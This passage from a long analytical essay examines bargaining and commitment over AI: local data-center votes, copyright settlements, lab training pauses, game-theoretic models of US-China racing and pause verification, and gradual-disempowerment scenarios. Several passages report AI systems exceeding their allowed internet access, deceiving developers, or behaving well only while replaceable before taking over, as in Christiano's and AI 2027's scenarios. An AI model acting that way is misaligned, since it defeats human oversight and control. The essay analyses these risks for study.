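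Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Developers can point to tax revenue and construction jobs, but most of those jobs end when the building is finished, while nearby residents still share their water and power grid with it.

Of the five cases, these votes come closest to what the incremental-bargains view predicts. Each vote affected a small part of the industry's plans, and dozens of communities decided separately. Also, if a developer breaks its promises to one town, the next town will probably hear about it.

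A vote can strengthen a town's position as well. If officials can't approve a data center without going back to the voters, a developer gains nothing by pressuring the officials and may have to offer better terms. This is a binding commitment of the kind Schelling described, though its purpose is mainly defensive. How much a town can demand depends on how many alternatives the developer has. Suppose a developer needs ten sites and 40 towns refuse. If 500 towns have suitable land and power, the refusals hardly matter, but if only 50 do, the developer needs all ten that remain, and each can demand a lot.

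Voters can repeal a restriction later, but they can't easily remove a data center once it's built. That may be a good reason to refuse one while its benefits are still unclear.

Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the near-sweep doesn't prove that most American towns oppose data centers. The voters also didn't decide who controls the models. A company that can't build in one county can build in another and keep the same control over its AI. If enough towns refused, computing capacity would grow more slowly, but this could help the companies that already have the most.

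### Copyright

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use," depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its harm to the market for the original. Authors and publishers say that AI developers take their work without paying and use it to build products that compete with them. Developers say that a model learns general patterns from the works and produces something new.

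Courts haven't settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges accepted the fair use defense for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool, but the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

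ROSS had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, pursued the case for five more years, although the defunct start-up had little left to give it. Thomson Reuters probably mainly wanted a rule that would bind later competitors. This resembles the chain store that fights an early competitor at a loss, except that a court ruling can deter companies that don't fear Thomson Reuters itself.

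Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was over the millions of pirated books it downloaded in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. He later let the authors sue as a group.

A dispute over one book would have been a minor expense for Anthropic, but combining the claims meant that a single trial could have threatened the company's survival. Federal law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per work in most cases, depending partly on whether the copying was willful. For the roughly 500,000 books in the settlement, the total could have been from $375 million to $75 billion. The parties settled for about $3,000 per book, four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

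Anthropic had acted first and left the authors to respond, as an aggressor does in salami tactics. Whether Anthropic gained from this depends on how much time it saved. Judge Alsup saw no problem with buying printed books and scanning them for training. Buying 500,000 books at $20 each would have cost $10 million. The settlement cost 150 times as much, but it came years after the downloads. By Todd's estimate, Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed penalty that arrives two years late is a hundredth as large relative to the company's revenue. Late penalties therefore deter fast-growing companies much less than their size suggests.

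The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. Authors and AI companies will still have to deal with each other, because developers want new writing and the settlement covers only past conduct. Either side can now use $3,000 per book as a reference point, although that amount settled a piracy claim and was not a license fee.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

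The fifth case involved no direct bargaining. In August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model that had fallen short in alignment tests, but released a later model in November.

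Anthropic acted without an incident prompting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

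The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and rivals can keep training.

However, this doesn't measure how much Anthropic loses from the delay. Suppose a pause sets the company back by six days, and there is an even chance that a rival would have reached dangerous capabilities first. The world then gains at most three days on average, while Anthropic loses six days relative to developers that kept going. A single developer has little reason to accept this loss for so small a benefit unless it also expects better security, a better reputation or similar restraint from others.

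If several developers paused together, none would fall behind the others, and the world would gain more time. Amodei's announcement could be a first step toward this, like one of Schelling's small preparatory bargains, since a six-week delay is much less risky than an open-ended halt. But rivals can't verify from an announcement that training has stopped, and it's too early to know how they will respond.

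Another of Anthropic's measures may eventually matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new generation takes three months to produce, the wait makes the cycle about 15% longer. If AI shortens the cycle to six weeks, the wait adds a third, and at two weeks it doubles the cycle. A fixed delay therefore slows self-improvement most when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when competitors would put the most pressure on Anthropic to drop it.

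These are voluntary commitments to hold back, the reverse of what happens in a commitment race. They're also easy to undo, and OpenAI has already ended its pauses.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who bargained | Largest stake | Can they undo the result? | Must they deal again? | Aggressive commitment | Did it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Anthropic and the federal government | Billions in revenue, and military access to a leading model | Contracts and bans, yes; a legal precedent, only with difficulty | Yes, as new models arrive | Yes, a public ultimatum and a public refusal | Neither has won the other's agreement, but other suppliers may have given way |
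| Accord | Six companies and the White House | The chance of stricter regulation | Yes, easily | Yes | None visible | No test yet |
| Data centers | Voters and developers in 10 states | A few building projects at a time | Restrictions, yes; finished buildings, hardly | Developers must deal with many other towns | Voters' restrictions, mostly defensive | It limited construction locally; the wider effect is unclear |
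| Copyright | Authors, publishers and AI companies | Up to $75 billion in one class action | Payments and past training, no; future terms, yes | Usually, though ROSS had closed | Copying before asking permission | It cost far more than buying the books, but may have saved time |
| Pauses | Nobody directly | A few weeks of a developer's lead | Yes, easily | Yes | None; both companies held back | Anthropic's training delay may gain the world 2 to 3 days |

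The most hostile dispute was the one where a powerful buyer could tie a small contract to a large part of the seller's business. Each side also had an audience it didn't want to back down in front of. This fits the theory, but five cases can't establish a pattern, especially when they attracted attention for different reasons.

Most bargains over AI, such as a contract change between a hospital and its supplier, never reach a court or a newspaper, so famous disputes make conflict look more common than it is. Some of the largest bargains may be hidden too. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and outsiders can see little of what either side asked for. All five cases are also American. Anthropic could sue its own government and keep most of its business while the case continued, but a company in a country without independent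 courts might have given in at once.

The cases may also have little to do with control over advanced AI. Even if all five had gone the other way, a few companies would probably still be training the strongest models, with much the same power over them. The parties argued about how the military may use one company's product, where to put buildings and what to pay for books. They didn't settle who could shut down a self-improving system, or who would control it if it worked.

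Counting bargains can also make the stakes look more divided than they are, because one ruling may set the terms of many later deals. Suppose a precedent will govern 1,000 future contracts, each worth 1, and winning it would give one side an extra tenth of each. That side gains 100 by winning the first case, though the contract in dispute is worth only 1, so it has good reason to commit as firmly as it would in a single large confrontation. The Pentagon dispute began with two clauses in one company's contract, but if the full appeals court agrees to rehear it, the judges will decide how much power the government has over all its contractors.

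## Rivalry between states: strategic analysis and the record so far

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, and towns could vote on data centers, because both sides in those disputes were subject to courts and election laws. No such authority governs the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI. Each has only one rival of comparable strength, and a state that came to dominate the other might never need its cooperation again. A decisive moment is therefore more plausible between them than in any dispute inside one country.

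Some American officials already describe AI as a race with a single winner. In 2024, a congressional commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches the best people at most mental work, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that a country in such a race could lose it, start a war or lose control of the AI.

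### Why a rival might attack first

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of a race usually do, that the first state to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but it argues that together they make racing very dangerous.

If the assumptions hold, a rival has to attack before the leading state finishes the system, because the rival would be too weak afterward. It might choose a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centers and chip factories, hoping that the leader wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. The leader can avoid this danger if its rivals don't understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumptions. It can also avoid it by hiding the project, which is unlikely to work for one so large. Rivals might also hold back if they expect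 to win, but then the leader could easily lose.

Nuclear weapons make an attack much less attractive. For example, a government might see a 50% chance that a rival's project will let the rival dominate it, which would be a loss of 100. An attack would certainly stop the project, but it would bring a loss of 10 and a 5% chance of nuclear war, a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 60 from attacking and 50 from holding back, so the government holds back. If it put the chance of domination at 80%, it would attack. But if the attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, it would not be worthwhile however likely domination was.

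Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons to doubt a preventive war. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it's hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

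Disbelief among policymakers is a weak safeguard because it could disappear quickly. It also makes governments careless about losing control of AI.

### Would the winner really dominate?

The argument depends on one state gaining a large military advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first would provide one. A state might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's. The rival could also sabotage the project or steal the model, since AI companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government. And if AI improved fast enough to open a large lead, its developers would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no state would dominate. Fearon, whose bargaining models were discussed earlier, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI.

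Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these doubts affect the choice to race. The numbers below indicate only which outcomes a state prefers:

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is also very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate either | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the last row, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on Katzke and Futerman's further claims that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits make mutual restraint even slightly better than racing alone, each state will hold back as long as it trusts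 the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

States could also deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this approach deserves study but could easily become unstable. If projects became hard to sabotage secretly, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Better chips and methods would also eventually allow dangerous projects to run without large, visible data centers.

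### How a shared disaster can fail to deter

A state that doesn't attack may still rush to deploy its own AI first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the danger of a global disaster may have no effect on this decision.

Two states are close to deploying extremely powerful AI. Whichever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the first state gets a prize worth V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The two payoffs are:

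First state: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second state: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is therefore better whenever πV is larger than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Let V be 100, I be 10 and π be 90%. If each state loses 2,000 in a disaster, the first state can expect 90 − 200 − 10 = −120 and the second −200, so going first is better by 80. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the expected payoffs are −1,920 and −2,000, and going first is still better by 80.

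With the smaller disaster, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth at least 233, or at least 456 if we count both states' losses. But a state does better by going first than second once the prize exceeds about 11. Tan calls the range from 11 to 233 the "suicide region" because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse disaster makes the region larger, extending it to 2,233 for a disaster of 20,000.

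In Tan's model, a state that waits suffers the disaster anyway, whereas under nuclear deterrence a state that doesn't attack can usually expect to avoid war.

The danger grows if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, it expects to lose 400 instead of 200 by letting the rival go first. The advantage of going first rises from 80 to 280. Tan calls the extra 200 a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. Both states may believe their own AI is safer, but at least one must be wrong.

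However, the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if given the chance. If the rival might hold back, and neither state loses anything if both hold back, then going first brings −120 for certain, while waiting brings −200 only if the rival deploys. A state should then go first only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy. For the disaster of 20,000, that threshold rises to 96%. A worse disaster can therefore deter a state, provided it believes that its rival may hold back.

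Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also find that a high enough risk can prevent an endless race. They model two companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop, watches the other, and can pause or resume at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and once the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

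When racing adds little risk of disaster, the two companies race forever. At intermediate levels of risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research ("pacing"), depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. If racing makes profits grow 10% a year and pacing makes them grow 5%, both companies prefer pacing once racing adds a disaster risk of more than 5% a year. The risk may have to be higher than that for pacing to last, because each company can gain by temporarily pulling ahead.

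Tan's game ends with one irreversible deployment and a single winner, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model neither company ever wins for good and each can respond to what the other does. This is the difference that matters most for the incremental-bargains view, because the same kind of disaster can deter a series of small steps but fail to deter a single decisive one. Secrecy weakens the deterrent even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a company that can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

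### Promises from a state that may soon be dominant

A leading state could try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what could make such a promise credible. They focus on the fear that the United States would use AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling".

The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, penalties that seem large today may mean little to a state that has become far more powerful, which is the commitment problem behind Powell's condition. Second, governments change, and gaining great power may change what leaders want.

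A gesture that requires a large sacrifice does little to reassure a rival. Suppose peace is worth 10 to a restrained state and 100 to an aggressive one, because peace gives the aggressive state time to become dominant. Both would sacrifice 9 to keep the peace, but only the aggressive state would sacrifice 11, so neither sacrifice would reassure the rival.

A deposit that the state loses only if it breaks its promise would work better, but it would have to be worth more than domination. More ambitiously, a state could build AI that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check that no secret model lacked the restriction. The Pentagon rejected two much narrower limits in its contract with Anthropic, so it would probably resist this one.

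Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more realistic if rivals are uncertain. For example, a rival might attack only if it saw more than a 20% chance that the United States would become dominant and abuse its power. If the rival is sure of US dominance and thinks abuse is 50% likely, a US promise of restraint has to reduce that chance by more than half to prevent an attack. But if it sees only a 50% chance that AI can provide such dominance and a 60% chance that the United States would then achieve it, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%, so it has no reason to attack even without a promise. This reassurance would weaken as evidence grew that AI could provide such dominance.

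### Why a pause becomes harder to verify

Two states could instead agree to pause and inspect each other. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower is six months behind the leader and learns mostly by copying it. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Both states then pause, but they keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A state that secretly resumes later in the pause can therefore move faster. By month 12, a cheating follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and by month 24 only 5.7. The visible gap between the two states hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as much time to discover the cheating and respond.

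Inspections have to be good enough to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's example, a state's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if it's caught and the race resumes. Complying is better if the chance of catching a cheater in time is at least 32%, since 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2 is about 2.5. Each state gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on inspections.

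| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Inspection cost for each state | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both states also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts for 25.5 months. All three periods are shorter than some proposed pauses, such as the five-year pause by the United States and China in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

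A more equal rivalry is harder to manage. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can initially catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the basic inspection cost.

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the problem, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model also treats any overtaking as decisive, even though the leader in the main example still reaches the final level of AI first. If the risk of disaster is as high as in the scenario Gan used, the threat to restart the race after a violation wouldn't be believable at first, because restarting would be too dangerous. The agreement would then work only from about month 6 to month 10.

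Whatever the exact dates, a pause that stops research but lets chips accumulate makes a later breakout faster. Limiting new chips as well would slow a breakout but would require more inspection.

### Chips, minerals and the Manchester Compact

So far, the United States and China have fought over AI mainly through trade. These are some of the main moves:

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
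| July 2023 | China announces export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its restrictions to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | The United States adds more restrictions, and a day later China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to it |
| January to May 2025 | The United States announces limits on chip exports to most of the world, then drops them before companies have to comply |
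| April to August 2025 | The United States blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allows them for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discourage companies from buying it |
| October to November 2025 | China announces broad controls on rare earths, then suspends them after the two presidents meet, while the United States suspends a new rule of its own |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share |
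| November 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

Before the latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from foreign data centers without importing the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the rule would stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions.

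Most of the moves by the United States and China since 2022 look like repeated adjustment, with both governments tightening and loosening their rules and responding to each other with limited measures. Both have a reason to hold back, because the United States relies on China for critical minerals and China relies on American chips. If the US government were convinced that AI would soon decide who dominates the world, it probably wouldn't allow sales of better chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues write that China doesn't yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence.

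However, the United States and China are bargaining over chips, which are a source of power, as territory is in Fearon's model. A state that can't get enough chips today may be less able to resist stricter rules later. China's efforts to manage without American chips could protect it from that, but they also give each country less to lose from a complete break. Four years of small bargains don't rule out a confrontation, because both sides can keep making them right up to a large shift in power.

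Chip controls could also affect a future pause. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it copies the leader lengthens that time to 14.9. Better security at AI companies may therefore do more than chip controls to give the leader time to respond. The model doesn't include the resentment and fear that controls cause in the targeted country, which could make that country less willing to sign an agreement.

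Britain has proposed bringing in more countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office reported that Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham announced the plan on November 30, so it's too early to know whether the United States and China will support it.

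Both countries belong to the G20, and a broad agreement on general principles would give other members a shared standard for judging them. But it wouldn't slow the growth of computing power or limit what either country could build. Disclosure and independent checks could help more, because inspectors would gain experience and governments would get used to sharing information before they had to verify a pause.

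### When a state would gain by committing early

The most dangerous early commitment might be a threat to attack any AI project that passes a certain limit. A state that expects its rival's data centers to be better protected next year has a reason to make the threat now, and perhaps to automate the attack to make the threat credible. The rival has a reason to make its project impossible to stop before it hears the threat. If both act in time, neither can back down to avoid the attack.

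A public commitment to deploy first could easily backfire. In the game of Chicken, a driver who sees that the other can't swerve should give way, but in Tan's model, a state that learns its rival will certainly deploy should try to deploy even sooner. The commitment works only if the rival can't move faster or becomes convinced that it has already lost.

Several partial agreements would reduce the incentive to go first, even without a full pause. If the winner gave the other state 20% of the prize in the earlier example, the advantage of going first would fall from 80 to 44. Each state would then go first only if it thought its rival was more than 76% likely to deploy, instead of 60%. A share of about 45% would remove the advantage. But a dominant winner might refuse to share the prize. States could reduce this problem by sharing benefits, such as access to models or medical discoveries,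 in installments while each can still respond if the other stops.

Advance notice of large training runs would help a state that wrongly fears that a rival is about to deploy. Tan warns that reliable monitoring can also set off a sprint when a rival really is close, and recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

Sharing safety methods may be easier because neither state has to give up its lead. In the example with chances of 90% and 80%, a state that trusts only its own safety work should go first if it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to deploy. If both states used the same methods and could verify this, the threshold would return to 60%.

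## Scenarios in which small steps lead to an irreversible outcome

People could lose control of AI for good through a long series of small steps, none of which looks decisive at the time. Nothing like this has happened yet, so the evidence is mostly scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might go.

A scenario can show that each step follows believably from the one before, given the scenario's assumptions, but it can't show how likely the whole path is. If a path has five steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path is only 33% likely. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* (2019) that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." But an outcome can be much more likely than any single path to it. If 20 independent paths lead to the same outcome and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one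 of them happens is also 33%.

Scenarios can also separate assumptions that people tend to combine. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, sorts its five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, because the same starting point can lead to very different results.

### How sensible bargains could weaken people

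In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI trying to seize power. People now influence all three deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because these systems can't run without them, but AI could remove that need.

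In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies have to produce what people want because people earn and spend most of the money. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Wages could start falling too late to give much warning. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

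Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could create and spread ideas by itself. A small example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, those posts became training data for later models, and even other companies' models can easily slip into similar behavior.

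States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI profits to one that lives off oil and can ignore its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, though oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. An AI-run state could be worse than an oil state because it might not need human police or soldiers either.

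Using one of the three systems to correct another can weaken people's influence elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves a real problem, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also restricts AI propaganda, it gains more control over what citizens believe. Giving voters more power would limit the government, but would also let AI influence it more by persuading voters.

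*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces one version of the scenario to a chain in which capable AI spreads, replaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, partly by making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that this protection lasts only while the state has a reason to provide it.

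### Five steps at an insurance company

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. Suppose an insurer hands its claims department to AI in five steps, each covering a fifth of the work and saving $3 million a year. Its rivals do the same and lower their prices, so refusing a step would leave the insurer $3 million a year behind them.

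The staff accept each step in return for a payment. While they do all the work, they can get half of the first year's saving. As AI takes over more of the work, a walkout would stop less of the business, so their payment shrinks in proportion. Returning the work to people also gets more expensive, because experienced staff leave and few remain to train replacements.

| Task handed to AI | Work the staff still do | Payment to staff | Cost of going back | Yearly loss that would justify going back |
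|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims | 80% | $1.5 million | $2 million | $3.4 million |
| Settling small claims | 60% | $1.2 million | $8 million | $7.6 million |
| Settling large claims | 40% | $0.9 million | $18 million | $12.6 million |
| Setting premiums | 20% | $0.6 million | $32 million | $18.4 million |
| Checking the AI's decisions | 0% | $0.3 million | $50 million | $25 million |

The last column is the yearly saving the insurer would give up, plus the cost of going back spread over five years.

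The staff get $4.5 million in total. If they had bargained over all five steps at the start, when a walkout would have stopped everything, they could have got $7.5 million. Splitting one large bargain into small ones therefore hurt the side that was losing power, much as it does in Fearon's model.

Now suppose the AI wrongly rejects many valid claims, and the resulting lawsuits will eventually cost the insurer $10 million a year. The insurer would go back to human decisions after two steps but not after three. The third step is the point of no return, but nobody could have known that without knowing how large the loss would be. If the loss were $20 million a year, the point of no return would be the fifth step. The insurer's calculation leaves out harm to customers who never sue.

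If all insurers went back together, none would fall behind, and a loss of $10 million a year would justify going back even after the fifth step. A regulator could require this, but it may have replaced its own examiners with AI to save money. Governments also have rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

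The insurer can protect itself by keeping some experienced staff in practice. If this kept the cost of going back at $2 million per step, a loss of $17 million a year, instead of $25 million, would be enough to justify going back after the fifth step. But the insurer has to pay those staff every year, and a rival without them can charge less.

### Accumulated damage and slow failure

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy and government may seem to work well throughout. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path to collapse in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible damage.

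In her illustration, set in 2040, AI has filled public debate with fakes, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments that no longer trust one another can't organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

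Suppose society can now survive a shock of up to size 100, and accumulated damage lowers this limit by 5 a year. Society would survive a cyberattack of size 60 in year 7, when the limit is 65, but not in year 9, when it is 55. People would probably blame the cyberattack, although the same attack two years earlier would have done no lasting harm.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one region spreads quickly, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why survivors could never rebuild, so the claim that the collapse would be permanent is the weakest part of the scenario.

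Most of the damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a side effect that nobody bargained over. A company and its customer can make a deal that suits them both but slightly weakens public trust. Thousands of such deals could do great harm even if everyone kept their promises.

In his 2019 essay, Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI reliably try to do what people want. AI then gets very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure. For example, if a police department asks AI to reduce reported crime, the number may fall because victims have stopped reporting. For a while, people fix such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct without AI's help, and that AI is itself pursuing something easy to measure. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and countries that slow down fall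 behind.

This decline could also end abruptly. Some AI systems might want influence for its own sake and behave well only while people could still replace them. Once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from many systems failing together, these systems have more to gain from taking over. At that point they are past the reputation threshold because they no longer need their counterparties. Christiano thought the takeover would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also be bloodless, with generals discovering that the military ignores their orders.

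Handling small failures well could make an irreversible outcome harder to foresee. If people fix every minor problem promptly, they may never experience a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to pay for expensive protection.

Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might be unable to undo such changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world would eventually oppose going back, and most of them would be AI systems.

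### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that such scenarios portray people as too passive. Jedlička objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it down. New technology has often provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize better than earlier workers did.

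People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a similar effect, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI before it exists. Fear of the technology could then lead to laws or unrest that prevent it from being built. Reactions would probably differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions are very different.

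The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, though only after the blackout. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organize, and answer that AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew, but they offer little evidence that it would. Americans' votes against data centers in November 2026 support Jedlička's view that people push back early. But the machine breakers didn't stop industrialization, and Jedlička acknowledges that a government that suppresses a revolt can come out stronger.

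If Jedlička is right, a gradual path would probably contain several turning points, and nobody could predict their dates. Suppose 100 employees are considering a strike. One will start alone, another will join once one person is striking, a third once two are, and so on, so all 100 end up on strike. If the second employee instead waits for two strikers, only the first employee strikes. A survey taken the day before would give almost the same results in both cases.

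This kind of resistance can turn many small bargains into one large one. A union that has accepted automation one department at a time may suddenly refuse all of it, and a government may have to choose between the union and the AI companies. People could win back a lot of influence this way, but the conflict would also give each side a reason to commit to demands in advance.

### Where AI 2027 and AI 2040 put the decisive moments

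The AI Futures Project has published one scenario about what would happen by default and another, *AI 2040* (also called Plan A), that is explicitly a recommendation to governments and not a forecast. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to both scenarios, explains how they do so.

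| | AI 2027 | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive moments | Late 2027, when evidence suggests that the leading AI is deceiving its developers | A treaty in the late 2020s, a pause in the mid-2030s and a handover of some powers to AI around 2040 |
| Who decides | A small committee of company leaders and officials | Mainly the American and Chinese governments |
| Result | Extinction, or rule by a small group | People run day-to-day policy, while AI has the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons |

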